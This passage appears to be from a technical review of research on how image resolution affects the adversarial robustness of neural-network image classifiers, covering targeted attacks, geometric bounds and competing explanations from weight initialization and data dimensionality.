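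Higher resolution need not lower this scale of robustness. Suppose a classifier averages each block of 4 by 4 pixels in a 256-pixel image and passes the result to a network trained on 64-pixel images shrunk in the same way. To shift one average by some amount with the smallest Euclidean change, an attacker has to shift all 16 pixels by that amount. The Euclidean change is four times as long as on the small image, but the mean squared change is the same. On this scale, the classifier would be as robust at 256 pixels as the original network was at 64, and it would be equally accurate. The networks trained on larger images were typically more accurate, so they may have gained accuracy from fine detail that is also easy to manipulate.

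### Choosing the wrong answer

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as "macarons" for a picture of pizza. The two-step argument shows how large a change to the image is enough in a cube with uniform probability, where α(b) is at most exp(−πb²).

The region with all the other labels usually covers more than half of the cube, so an ordinary attack needs only step two. A targeted attack also needs step one if the chosen label covers less than half. If its region has a volume of at least V₀, any distance greater than

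b₁ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

expands it to at least half of the cube. A further distance b then leaves out at most exp(−πb²) of the volume, or at most U times that share of a class with density at most U.

The extra distance b₁ does not depend on n. For V₀ = 10%, it is 0.86, while two random points in the cube are about 45 apart for images 64 pixels wide and 283 apart for images 400 pixels wide. The researchers hold the mean squared change fixed as n grows, so b grows like √n and b₁ becomes negligible relative to b. If b stayed constant, the ratio b₁/b would not shrink.

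The theorem requires U and V₀ to stay fixed as resolution rises. The measured λ rules out a moderate U for these images. The researchers estimate that each class occupies a minute part of the cube, so a classifier could label every photograph correctly and still give "macarons" almost no volume. This contradicts their argument for a fixed V₀, which is that an accurate classifier must give each label a reasonable share of the cube.

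In their experiments, targeted attacks on the most robust networks needed two to four times the mean squared change of ordinary attacks, averaged over target labels. As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, this ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3 on VegSeed and from 3.6 to 2.6 on Food-30, but rose from 3.5 to 3.9 on ResynthDB, with a dip in between. For the hardest target label, the ratios at 400 pixels were between 3.2 and 6.5. In the theorem, the extra distance b₁ is constant, but the measured extra Euclidean distance fell from 2.7 to 2.3 on VegSeed and rose from 1.7 to 3.2 on Food-30. Targeted attacks are therefore feasible in practice, but these results only weakly support the theorem's explanation.

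### Geometry or architecture

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive the 1/n rate without any assumption about the images. Training usually starts with random weights of typical size 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit, so that the unit's output has a similar size whatever n is. An attacker who shifts every input by t in the worst direction changes the output by about n·t/√n = t·√n. The t needed to change the output by a fixed amount therefore falls like 1/√n, and the mean squared change to the inputs falls like 1/n.

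Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for most common architectures before training and found that the dependence on n persisted after training, though stronger regularization (a penalty on steep responses to the input) weakened it. Concentration in Gaussian space and the usual choice of starting weights would each produce a 1/n fall, so measuring one could not show which was the cause. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues blame the classifiers, because extra resolution gives a classifier more information and ought to help it.

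Localization leaves room for a robust classifier, but it may also allow training to produce a vulnerable one. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated that CIFAR-10 images vary locally in only 9 to 32 of 3,072 dimensions, depending on the method. They analyzed two-layer networks trained to convergence on low-dimensional clusters, each with a small random offset in the directions that the data otherwise do not use. Training builds these offsets into the weights, where they act as constants and do no harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change an input along them to cause an error. The more unused directions there are, the smaller the change needed. In this model, needlessly high resolution makes a network more vulnerable without making it less accurate.

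Paiton and colleagues found that training methods affected the distance to the decision boundary much more than architecture or accuracy did, although their main comparison involved only two networks of the same family. On Food-30 at 400 pixels, the four undefended architectures differed less than fourfold in the mean squared change they withstood. Adversarial training increased that change 33-fold for ResNet-50 but only doubled it for CLIP.

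*The Role of Input Dimensionality* leaves open whether the effect of resolution comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry, from the structure of real images or from the design of neural networks. Its experiments cannot separate the three, because each increase in resolution gave the attacker more values to change, added detail to the images and required a newly trained network.
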